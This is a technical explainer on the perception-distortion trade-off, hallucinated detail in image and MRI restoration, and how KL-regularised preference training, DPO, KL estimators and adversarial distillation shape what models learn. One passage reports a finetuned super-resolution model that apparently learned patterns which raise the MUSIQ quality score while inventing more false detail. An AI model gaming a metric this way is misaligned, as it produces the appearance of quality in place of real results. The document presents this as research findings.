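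The uncertainty-perception function *U*(*P*) is the smallest entropy power that the restoration error can have, given the degraded image, when the outputs diverge from the real images by at most *P*. This divergence is stricter than the one Blau and Michaeli use for realism because it compares the outputs for each input with the posterior for that input, then averages over inputs. Perfect realism in this sense therefore requires posterior sampling. A network that always returns a crisp 3 for the doubtful plate doesn't meet this requirement, even if every 3 looks realistic.

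With perfect realism, the error's uncertainty is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. As in the squared-error argument, a posterior sample and the truth are independent draws from the same distribution. By the entropy power inequality, the difference between two independent variables has an entropy power at least as large as the sum of theirs. Each draw's entropy power is the inherent uncertainty, so the error's is at least twice that. In the Gaussian example it is exactly twice, or 1.0.

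This is consistent with Blau and Michaeli's *upper* limit of twice the minimum squared error, because their looser definition of realism also allows estimators that are more accurate than posterior sampling.

For imperfect realism, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues prove that *U*(*P*) is at least the inherent uncertainty multiplied by

η(*P*) = 2*a* − √((2*a* − 1)² − 1), where *a* = e^(2*P*/*d*)

They measure *P* by a Rényi divergence, which is related to KL. The factor η is 2 when *P* is zero and approaches 1 as *P* grows. They conclude that the trade-off is more severe for larger images. With *P* = 1, η is 1.04 for an image with one value but 1.75 for an image with 100. But η depends only on *P*/*d*, the divergence per value, so the difference disappears if that ratio stays the same.

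In this result, "uncertainty" refers to the spread of the errors rather than their size. A deterministic network's output is fixed for a given input, so it shifts the distribution of errors without widening it. Every deterministic network therefore has exactly the inherent uncertainty, the lowest possible value, even if it returns the same image for every input. The theorem describes the uncertainty added by sampling at random from the posterior, and doesn't measure how much false detail a deterministic network such as SRGAN invents.

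Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues also tested their theory on real restoration systems. They compared regression networks, GANs and diffusion models on fourfold super-resolution of a standard set of photographs, and diffusion models on inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture. They used three automatic quality scores as proxies for the divergence. In both tasks, no system combined low uncertainty with high quality, and near that combination small gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty. Higher uncertainty also went with higher distortion.

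These plots fit the theory only loosely. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so the researchers calculated an upper bound from the covariance of the errors. That bound can differ between two deterministic networks even though the quantity in the theorem is the same for both. A direct estimate on patches of 9 by 9 pixels showed the same trend. The experiments best support the familiar tradeoff between realism and distortion, and they include diffusion models in the comparison.

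### A flow model that became more accurate with a discriminator

A network far from the theoretical limit can improve in realism and accuracy together. In *VIVALDy*, Tonioni, Agostini and colleagues (2025) tested this on water flowing past a cylinder on an elastic mount. They recorded the velocity along the stream (*u*) and across it (*v*). An encoder compressed each snapshot, 416 by 194 points with two velocities each, into three numbers, and a decoder rebuilt the snapshot from them. The training loss combined a reconstruction error with an adversarial loss.

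They trained this model with adversarial weights of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002 and compared each version with one that had no discriminator. The test covered five kinds of flow and two velocity components, which makes ten comparisons for each weight:

| Adversarial weight | Error fell | No change | Error rose | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | −15.9% to 0% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 9 | −0.3% to +2.0% |
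| 0.002 | 3 | 0 | 7 | −0.8% to +2.8% |

The model trained with the highest weight on the adversarial loss was the most accurate. Its distribution of cross-stream velocities also moved closer to the real one in all five flows, by between 10% and 32%. For the velocity along the stream, errors were slightly lower, but the distribution matched the real one less well in four of the five flows.

This is consistent with the perception-distortion theorem, which limits only the best possible estimators and treats the degraded input as fixed. VIVALDy trains its encoder and decoder together, so a discriminator can change which information the encoder keeps in the three numbers. If the encoder keeps more of what matters, the theorem's limit changes.

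Most of the improvements are also small. The two large reductions, 15.9% and 8.6%, both come from a type of flow that was missing from the training data, and the others are at most 2%. Tonioni and colleagues report one value for each setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the small changes may be due to chance. The results suggest only that a discriminator doesn't always reduce accuracy and that a smaller adversarial weight doesn't always give better accuracy.

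The same study shows how regression can narrow a model's outputs. A separate network learned to predict the three numbers from the cylinder's movement alone. In one flow, 98.4% of its predictions fell inside the region of the true values, but only 51.4% of the true values fell inside the region of the predictions. In another flow, the figures were 97.5% and 28.7%. This combination of high precision and low recall doesn't by itself identify mode-seeking. In a GAN it would suggest missing modes, but a predictor that averages over the possible answers also gives too narrow a range, as the posterior means did in the Gaussian example.

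### Diffusion models invent detail too

The diffusion models that have largely replaced GANs still have to fill in whatever the degraded image doesn't determine. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace how false detail gets in. Many diffusion restorers alternate between two steps. The model produces a slightly cleaner image, based on what images usually look like, and a correction then moves that image towards agreement with the measured data. If the data contain little information about some part of the image, the correction has little effect and the model's guess remains. In one of the paper's deblurred portraits, a widely used method called DPS added part of a pair of glasses to the person's face.

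*Hallucination Score* (2025) measures how often this matters in super-resolution. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, compares each output with the small input and the true image and gives a score from 1 (severe invention) to 5 (little or none). To check the scores, 11 people rated 276 images. GPT-4o differed from the average human rating about as much as the individual raters did. The main comparison used 3,000 image crops:

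| Method | Type | PSNR (dB) | Automatic quality score (MUSIQ) | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | Simple interpolation | 25.04 | 19.9 | 4.67 |
| Swin2SR | Regression network | 25.75 | 44.4 | 3.38 |
| StableSR | Diffusion | 23.26 | 65.9 | 3.36 |
| SeeSR | Diffusion | 23.68 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| PASD | Diffusion | 23.55 | 65.5 | 2.54 |

The invented details include feathers on a stone. Simple interpolation adds almost nothing and gets the best hallucination score by a wide margin, although its images are very blurred. The diffusion models produce the best-looking images and tend to invent the most, but one of them, StableSR, scored almost the same as the regression network. Image-quality scores are a poor guide to how much a model invents. Across the outputs of the four trained models, a higher MUSIQ score went with slightly more invention (a correlation of −0.23 with the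 hallucination score, where higher means less invention).

The score partly measures plausibility. By definition, it doesn't count a false detail as an error if a viewer wouldn't notice it as out of place. This is acceptable for holiday photographs, but in a medical scan a convincing false detail may be the most dangerous kind, and this score could miss it.

Replacing GANs has therefore not eliminated invented detail. The comparison above does not include a GAN, so it is harder to say whether the change has made the problem better or worse. Medical imaging methods can also invent detail without a discriminator or a diffusion model. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) collects examples from methods that combine a classical reconstruction algorithm with a trained network. One reconstruction added a fold to the surface of a brain,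 and another removed the evidence of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. Kc and colleagues also detected structures invented by a conventional method that does not use deep learning.

An accelerated MRI scan takes fewer measurements, so some details leave almost no trace in the data, and no reconstruction method can avoid the resulting errors. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a test in which researchers pasted such details into brain scans and simulated the measurements. A U-net, a common type of restoration network, returned nearly the same image whether or not the detail was present. If a patient had that feature, the reconstruction would lose it, and comparing the reconstruction with the measurements wouldn't reveal the loss.

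### Reducing false detail, or revealing it

Lowering the adversarial weight, the obvious remedy, made Blau and Michaeli's denoisers more accurate, but not VIVALDy. Errors caused by missing training examples or missing measurements remain even at a weight of zero, as they did in the L1 network trained without tumour examples and in the U-net.

Changing what the judge measures has produced larger gains. *Hallucination Score* finetuned SeeSR and PASD with a reward for resembling the true image in the features of an image-recognition network, plus a smaller reward based on the MUSIQ quality score. The hallucination score, where higher means fewer noticeable inventions, rose from 2.99 to 3.85 for SeeSR and from 2.54 to 3.74 for PASD. Both models' quality scores also rose. However, their images were further from the truth pixel by pixel, with PSNR falling by 0.7 dB for SeeSR and 1.0 dB for PASD.

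Such a reward can easily go wrong. In another trial, they rewarded SeeSR for low squared error instead of similar features and set the weight of the quality term at 0.005. PSNR rose to 25.63 dB and MUSIQ to 75.0, both well above the original model's figures. The hallucination score fell to 1.61. The model probably learned patterns that raise MUSIQ without looking right to a viewer who has the true image.

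Jin and colleagues leave the diffusion model unchanged and make its proposals steadier. Before each step, their method moves the image a short distance against the direction of the model's proposed change. It then computes the model's proposal at that point and applies the resulting change to the original position. In tests on faces with a large square missing, human judges preferred the new version to DPS in 91.9% of the cases that weren't ties, and in 91.1% when they could consult the true face. Accuracy also improved. Many comparisons ended in ties on deblurred photographs of more varied subjects. The method can't recover what the square covered, so even a better face may not match the true one.

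Another approach is to show several restorations instead of one. If a network samples correctly from the posterior of the doubtful number plate, the chance that five samples all show a 3 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so an investigator would usually see at least one 8. The average of *k* samples has an expected squared error of *V* + *V*/*k*, where *V* is the posterior variance, so averaging ten samples reduces the error from twice the minimum to 1.1 times the minimum. But agreement between samples is reassuring only if the network has learned the right posterior. A generator whose output doesn't depend on its noise input gives five identical 3s, and a diffusion model trained only on healthy brains might leave the tumour out of every sample.

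Uncertainty maps mark the parts of an image where a restoration is doubtful. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues describe a family of methods called conformal prediction, which needs no retraining. Developers run the finished network on a calibration set of images with known answers, measure its errors, and choose ranges wide enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. On the plate, the pixels on the left of the digit would get a range from bare plate to ink, so the investigator would know not to trust that stroke. The guarantee holds on average over images that resemble the calibration set, so it can fail with a new scanner or an unfamiliar disease. Ranges for separate pixels also don't show which combinations of pixels belong together.

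When a full-quality reference exists, developers can check a restored scan for false structures directly. Kc and colleagues' method, sFRC, divides the scan and its reference into small patches and compares each pair at several levels of detail. It flags a patch if the two stop matching at too coarse a level. Experts set the threshold using known examples of false structures, and a stricter threshold catches more of them but also raises more false alarms. Developers can use sFRC to test a restoration method before a hospital adopts it, but it can't be used to check a patient's scan afterwards if the accelerated scan is the only one.

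## The distribution that preference training aims at

When an input has several possible answers, training with squared error favours a blurred average of them. Language models learn to imitate text with a related loss, but they keep the answers distinct. Preference training then gives the model a different target distribution, and how varied it is depends on the reward, the reference model and the regularisation strength β.

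### Supervised finetuning doesn't blur answers

Supervised finetuning, the usual step before preference training, minimises a forward KL divergence from the distribution of example answers. A language model can give each answer its own probability. If 60% of the example answers to a question about a bridge give 1903 and 40% give 1908, the loss is lowest when the model gives 1903 with 60% probability and 1908 with 40%.

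The closest text equivalent of blur is an answer that mixes parts of several examples. Suppose the answers that give 1903 say the mayor opened the bridge, and those that give 1908 say the governor did. A model that chose the official without regard to the year would mix the two stories in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of its answers. A language model can avoid this because it chooses each token based on the earlier ones, but it has to learn which official goes with which year.

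Stray low-quality output is a more typical fault. Forward KL barely penalises a small leak of probability, like the one Zucchet and Linderman found in pretrained models. If a model gives 0.1% of its probability at every step to tokens that no good answer would contain, its loss rises by only 0.001 nats per token, but 39% of its 500-token answers will contain at least one such token. Reinforcement learning can correct this more directly, because it scores complete answers that the model has written.

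### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer *y*, *p*_ref(*y*) the reference model's probability for it, and *R*(*y*) its reward. RLHF trains the model to maximise

*J*(*q*) = (average of *R*(*y*) over the model's answers) − β KL(*q* ‖ *p*_ref)

If the model could take any distribution at all, the best one would be

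*G*(*y*) = *p*_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this in a few lines:

1. The logarithm of the optimum is log *G*(*y*) = log *p*_ref(*y*) + *R*(*y*)/β − log *Z*.
2. KL(*q* ‖ *G*) is the average of log *q*(*y*) − log *G*(*y*) over the model's answers. Substituting the first line gives KL(*q* ‖ *G*) = KL(*q* ‖ *p*_ref) − (average reward)/β + log *Z*.
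3. The first two terms on the right equal −*J*(*q*)/β, so *J*(*q*) = β log *Z* − β KL(*q* ‖ *G*).

Since *Z* doesn't depend on *q*, maximising *J* is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to *G*. The KL in the penalty is different because it compares the model with the reference model. The equivalence holds even when the model can't match *G*, in which case the optimum is the distribution with the smallest reverse KL to *G* among those the model can represent.

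To see how β shapes the target, suppose a reward model slightly prefers a confident wrong answer about the bridge to a hesitant right one. The reference probabilities and rewards in this table are invented:

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 | Target at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1908" | 30% | 1.0 | 38% | 82% | Almost 100% |
| "I think 1903, though I'm not certain" | 50% | 0.8 | 52% | 18% | 3 in a billion |
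| All other answers | 20% | 0 | 9% | 0.002% | Practically 0 |

At β = 0.1, the target still includes both years but almost none of the stray answers. At β = 0.01, it has lost 1903 as well. The low β narrows the target to one year, and that year is the wrong one because the judge prefers it. If the rewards for the two years were swapped, the target would be just as narrow but would give the right date.

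### Small reward gaps, large probability ratios

GX-Chen and colleagues study the target by comparing two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂. *Z* cancels out of the comparison:

log(*G*(*y*₁)/*G*(*y*₂)) = log(*p*_ref(*y*₁)/*p*_ref(*y*₂)) + (*R*(*y*₁) − *R*(*y*₂))/β

If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, their relative probability in the target distribution depends only on β and the gap between their rewards. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ (e¹⁰⁰) times as likely, and a gap of just 0.0023 makes it ten times as likely. A learned reward model is unlikely to be that precise, so at this β its small errors could give one of two equally good answers nearly all the probability.

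The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. *R* and β appear in the formula only as the ratio *R*/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

When two answers have equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β. Equal rewards are common when rewards are verifiable, because every correct answer typically scores 1 and every wrong one 0. If one correct proof is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also 15 times as likely under the target. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between the two proofs.

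When the rewards and the reference probabilities both differ, β decides which answer the target favours. The two are equally likely when

β = (*R*(*y*₂) − *R*(*y*₁)) / (log *p*_ref(*y*₁) − log *p*_ref(*y*₂))

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a small simulated model that chose among 100 tokens. One mode had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model. The other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. According to the formula, the preferred mode should change at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained model preferred the lower-reward mode at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward mode at β = 0.10. The formula also predicts that the higher-reward mode is less than twice as likely as the other at β = 0.10, but about ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01.

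GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings often specify a narrow target, so a model can lose variety even if its training works perfectly. When rewards are unequal and β is small, this follows directly from the formula. When rewards are equal, it depends on the definition of "narrow". They call a target multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability, so the target isn't multimodal if the reference model gives some of these answers much lower probability than others. But the target is still exactly as varied among the correct answers as the reference model was, so the objective neither adds nor removes variety among them.

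### A forward-KL penalty has a different target

Since forward KL favours covering modes, one might expect a forward-KL penalty to protect variety. The objective would then be the average reward minus β KL(*p*_ref ‖ *q*). GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

*G*_fwd(*y*) = β *p*_ref(*y*) / (Λ − *R*(*y*))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. As β gets smaller, Λ moves closer to the highest reward, and the probability concentrates on the best answers.

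The forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties still concentrate the policy at very different rates. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 50% each, their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and β is 0.001. With the forward-KL penalty, Λ is about 1.0005, and the better answer is about 200 times as likely as the other. With the reverse-KL penalty, the ratio is about 10⁴³, so in practice the worse answer never appears.

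This difference affects how strongly one can state the conclusion. The 2025 preprint holds that mode coverage depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities, not on the type of KL. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), gives the penalty a larger role, describing it as determining both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. The ratios of 200 and 10⁴³ fit the conference version better.

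A forward-KL penalty also doesn't turn training into forward-KL minimisation. To minimise KL(*h* ‖ *q*) for some fixed target *h*, training would have to follow the slope *h*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) for each answer. The slope of the penalised objective is *R*(*y*) + β *p*_ref(*y*)/*q*(*y*). Apart from an overall scale, the two match only if

*h*(*y*) = β *p*_ref(*y*) + (*R*(*y*) + *c*) *q*(*y*)

for some constant *c*. Unless all the rewards are equal, this *h* changes whenever the model changes, so it isn't a fixed target. The reason is that the reward term still averages over the model's own answers, whichever KL the penalty uses.

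Minimising the forward KL to *G* would mean training by maximum likelihood on samples from *G*. Such samples are hard to get, but some methods come close by sampling many answers, keeping those with high rewards and finetuning the model on them. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest viewing this filtering as an approximation to forward-KL training.

### Does a positive probability prevent collapse?

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. They train a generator to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and a reward model to catch them, with a KL penalty in both objectives. They argue that the generator can't collapse to a few outputs because *G*(*y*) is the reference probability times an exponential, which is always positive. If the reference model gives every output some probability,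 so does *G*.

An answer can keep a positive probability that is too small to matter. In the bridge example, 1903 has a probability of 3 in a billion at β = 0.01, so a million sampled answers would have about a 0.3% chance of including it.

The test also can't distinguish a varied language model from a collapsed one. A standard language model gives every possible token some probability, however it was trained, so it would pass even without a KL penalty. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest payoffs as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero. A KL penalty can preserve variety, but how much depends on β and on the differences in reward between responses.

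### When every correct answer earns the same reward

Models trained with verifiable rewards often lose variety too. This is harder to explain because the target distribution keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers. Dymetman examines this case, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Without a penalty, the objective can't distinguish between a model that always gives the same correct answer and one that gives many different correct answers. Both have an average reward of 1. Any positive β breaks the tie. If a share *A* of the reference model's answers is correct, the share in the target is

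*A* e^(1/β) / (1 − *A* + *A* e^(1/β))

A target of 90% correct answers requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model gets 10% right, and about 0.45 if it gets half right. Dymetman therefore argues that the intended share of correct answers is a more meaningful setting than β.

As β approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the distribution one would get by sampling from the reference model and throwing away every wrong answer. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, it has the smallest reverse KL to the reference model. A very small β therefore doesn't collapse the target here, though it does when the rewards differ.

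Dymetman's explanation for the collapse is that real models may be unable to represent this target. When β is small, even a slight gain in the share of correct answers outweighs the penalty for moving far from the reference model. If the model can't produce all the correct answers without also producing wrong ones, it scores higher on the training objective by repeating a few correct answers it can produce reliably.

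A toy experiment illustrates the mechanism with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was correct if its first and last digits matched. Nine of the 27 possible sequences were correct, and the reference model produced a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model could use only the second digit when choosing the third, so it couldn't make the last digit depend on the first. The model that chose an official without regard to the year had the same limitation. Dymetman calculated the results exactly, so they contain no sampling noise.

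| β | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The model could safely repeat a digit, so at β = 0.2 it kept the three sequences that consist of one repeated digit. At lower values of β it kept only one of them.

The same model could have stayed closer to the filtered model. Its best fit by total variation had a distance of about 0.37, compared with 0.67 for the collapsed version. Its best fit by forward KL also covered the correct sequences much better, but only about 39% of its outputs were correct, hardly more than for the reference model. Reverse KL gave nearly perfect accuracy but almost no variety. The better choice between the two KL fits depends on whether users want one reliable answer or several different ones.

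Dymetman presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. Limits on what the model can represent can't fully explain the collapse. When Dymetman let the third digit depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent the filtered model exactly, but training from the reference model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depended on the path training took.

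An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked a 3-billion-parameter language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave either answer a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. The model was able to produce both numbers, but all except one of the ordinary training runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. According to the formula, the target distribution should have kept the original preference for 1 without removing 2, unless the original model almost never chose 2.

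The small size of the KL penalty helps explain why training can miss its target distribution. Suppose 75% of the original model's valid answers are 1 and 25% are 2. Always answering 1 increases the KL by log(1/0.75), or 0.29 nats, compared with keeping both in proportion. At β = 0.001, that lowers the objective by only about 0.0003, while a single invalid answer lowers the reward by a whole point. Random variation between training batches can easily hide such a small difference. Once the model has stopped answering 2, it no longer gets the rewards that would lead it to give that answer again.

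Reverse KL can't be used to aim for the filtered model directly, because it is infinite for a model with any chance of giving a wrong answer, which includes every standard language model. The forward KL from the filtered model is finite, but estimating it requires samples of correct answers.

### Which divergence DPO minimises

Some descriptions of DPO call it a forward-KL method and others call it mode-seeking. Both can be right, because they compare different distributions.

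DPO starts from the optimum *G* and works backwards. If a model *q* were the optimum for some reward, that reward would have to be

*R*(*y*) = β log(*q*(*y*)/*p*_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*

DPO can therefore treat the language model itself as a reward model. It usually relates rewards to human choices through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is σ(*R*(*y*₁) − *R*(*y*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The unknown *Z* cancels in the subtraction. DPO then adjusts *q* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

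The penalty behind this formula is the reverse KL between the trained model and the reference model, as in RLHF. The loss is maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising a forward KL between the recorded choices and the choices that the trained model implies. Because this KL doesn't compare distributions of whole answers, minimising it doesn't guarantee that the model will cover every good answer.

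A good fit to divided opinions can produce a very narrow model. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reference model gives both the same probability, and β is 0.1. DPO fits these preferences perfectly when the reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The trained model is then (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800, times as likely to write A as B. If everyone in the data prefers A, then for any β the loss keeps falling as this ratio grows, without reaching a minimum.

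In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) use "mode-seeking" in another sense, to describe how fast training moves probability between answers. Supervised methods, which they call mode-covering, only raise the probability of good answers, while reinforcement learning and DPO also lower the probability of bad ones. Tajwar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning and some variants of methods like DPO therefore build up probability on a subset of high-reward answers more quickly.

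This kind of mode-seeking doesn't imply a different final target. According to Tajwar and colleagues, all these methods have the same optimum in theory, but reaching it would require complete data and unlimited computation. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Training can therefore lower the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected one's falls further. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared, which may be good or bad.

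### When the code applies a different penalty

The formula for *G* assumes that training applies the intended penalty. A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to calculate the KL exactly, so training software estimates it from samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that an accurate estimate of the KL can still give the wrong gradient (the direction in which training changes the model).

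The simplest estimate of the reverse KL, often called K1, is log(*q*(*y*)/*p*_ref(*y*)) for an answer *y* sampled from the model. Its average is exactly the reverse KL, but if engineers add K1 to the loss and let the software differentiate it, its average gradient is zero. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, a small increase in A's score raises log *q*(A) at a rate of 0.2 and lowers log *q*(B) at a rate of 0.8. Weighted by how often each answer comes up, the effects cancel, since 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The penalty then adds noise but doesn't hold the model near the reference.

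The calculation doesn't account for how changing the model also changes which answers it samples. Engineers can correct this by subtracting β times K1 from each answer's reward. Reinforcement learning then makes an answer less likely if the model has become much more likely than the reference model to write it.

Another popular estimate, K3, is *p*_ref/*q* − 1 − log(*p*_ref/*q*). It also averages to the reverse KL and usually varies less from sample to sample. But differentiating K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the *forward* KL, KL(*p*_ref ‖ *q*), which Tang and Munos call "reverse". In their experiments with a small set of possible outputs, training with K3 converged to *G*_fwd rather than *G*.

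GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, applies its penalty this way. For long answers, the result doesn't exactly match a forward-KL penalty either, because the software usually adds up a separate penalty for each token and leaves out how each token affects the penalties on later ones. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient isn't the gradient of any established divergence between distributions over whole answers.

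Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the main options by training language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems:

| Estimate | Where it is applied | Correct average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

"Collapsed" here describes a failed training run, not mode collapse. The option with the correct gradient produced the best models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training subject. But training with K3 in the loss was also stable, so a smooth run doesn't show that the software applied the intended penalty. Shah and colleagues add that even K1 in the reward is inexact when the samples come from an older version of the model, as they do in many large training systems.

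## Reward models and discriminators compared

The formula for the optimum of preference training treats the reward as fixed. In practice, the reward comes from a trained network, usually a reward model. The network can also be a discriminator, which changes the target of training.

| | Reward model | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pairs of answers, with a person's choice between them | Real examples and the model's own outputs, labelled by origin |
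| Input | A prompt and one answer | An output, with or without the input it belongs to |
| Updates | Usually none once the model's training starts | Regular updates as the model changes |
| Outputs of a model that satisfies it perfectly | The highest-scoring answer every time | The same distribution as the real examples |

A discriminator's training labels record whether each answer came from the example data or the model. They take almost no work to produce because nobody has to compare answers, but they don't indicate whether an answer is correct. If the example answer dates the bridge to 1908 and the model correctly writes 1903, training raises the discriminator's score for the answer with 1908.

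### What each judge rewards

Both judges can use the same Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model trained with it learns how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and those preferences don't depend on how often the model writes each answer. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal discriminator under this loss gives an answer *y* the score

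*D*(*y*) = log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) + a constant

Here *p* is the distribution of the examples, *q* is the model's distribution, and the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt. An answer therefore scores well if the model produces it less often than it appears in the examples.

Suppose 60% of the example answers about the bridge give 1903 and 40% give 1908, while the model writes 1903 in 90% of cases. Ignoring the constant, the discriminator gives 1903 a score of log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 and 1908 a score of log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, so training makes 1908 more common. Once the model matches the 60/40 split, an updated discriminator scores both answers equally and training no longer favours either one. If developers freeze the first discriminator instead, 1908 still scores 1.79 higher however often the model writes it, so without a penalty the best policy is to answer 1908 every time.

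A KL penalty changes both results. Here the reference model, *p*_ref, is the original model, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. With the frozen discriminator, the optimum is proportional to *p*_ref × (*p*/*p*_ref)^(1/β). With an ideal updated discriminator, training can settle only at a distribution proportional to *p*_ref^(β/(1+β)) × *p*^(1/(1+β)).

| β | Share of 1908, frozen discriminator | Share of 1908, updated discriminator |
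|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 36% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 40% |

Lowering β thus brings the model closer to the examples if the discriminator is updated, but drives it past them if the discriminator is frozen, and so is in effect an ordinary reward model.

Developers can update a reward model by collecting new human comparisons as the model being trained changes. This corrects the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers, but it doesn't turn the reward model into a discriminator, because the target is still whatever people like best.

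### Adversarial imitation learning

An image generator can learn from the gradient of the discriminator's output, which gives the direction in which to adjust each pixel. A language model produces discrete words, which can't be adjusted slightly, so it can instead be trained by reinforcement learning with the discriminator's score as the reward.

The idea comes from research on control tasks. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) studies how a policy can learn to copy an expert from recordings alone, without a reward. Simple supervised imitation needs a lot of data, because small mistakes lead the policy into situations the expert never met, where it makes more mistakes. A language model finetuned on someone else's answers has a similar problem, because it is trained to continue the other writer's text but has to continue its own in use.

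Ho and Ermon's method trains a discriminator to separate the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy receives a reward for confusing the discriminator (*Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, 2018). The theory uses the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Ho and Ermon proved that if nothing restricts the costs the method can learn, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. They don't recommend an exact match in practice, because the policy would have to avoid everything missing from a limited set of recordings.

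### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, brought the two kinds of judge together at Microsoft Research. They wanted a small student model to imitate a proprietary teacher that returns only text and not its probabilities. The standard approach is to finetune the student on the teacher's answers. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), adds a discriminator:

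1. In a warmup pass through the data, the student learns from the teacher's answers by supervised finetuning. The discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score, learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
2. The student then writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.
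4. The discriminator is trained on pairs made of one student answer and the teacher's answer to the same prompt. Its loss is −log σ(*D*(teacher's answer) − *D*(student's answer)).
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two more passes through the data.

Chi and colleagues train the discriminator with the same loss used for reward models, always treating the teacher's answer as the preferred one. They could therefore use existing reinforcement learning software, adding only the discriminator updates.

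The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations called LMSYS-Chat. The students were three Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3 models. To evaluate them, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and then rated both answers. A score of 50 means that the student did as well as GPT-4o. On 500 LMSYS-Chat prompts kept out of training, the scores were:

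| Student | Before distillation | Finetuning only | GAD | Average length with GAD (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |

The teacher scored 51.7, with an average length of 329 tokens. GAD also beat finetuning for every student on three other sets of prompts, where finetuning alone sometimes made the student worse. Human evaluators compared the GAD versions of three students with their earlier and finetuned versions. In almost all comparisons, they preferred the GAD version more than half the time and the other version less than 30% of the time.

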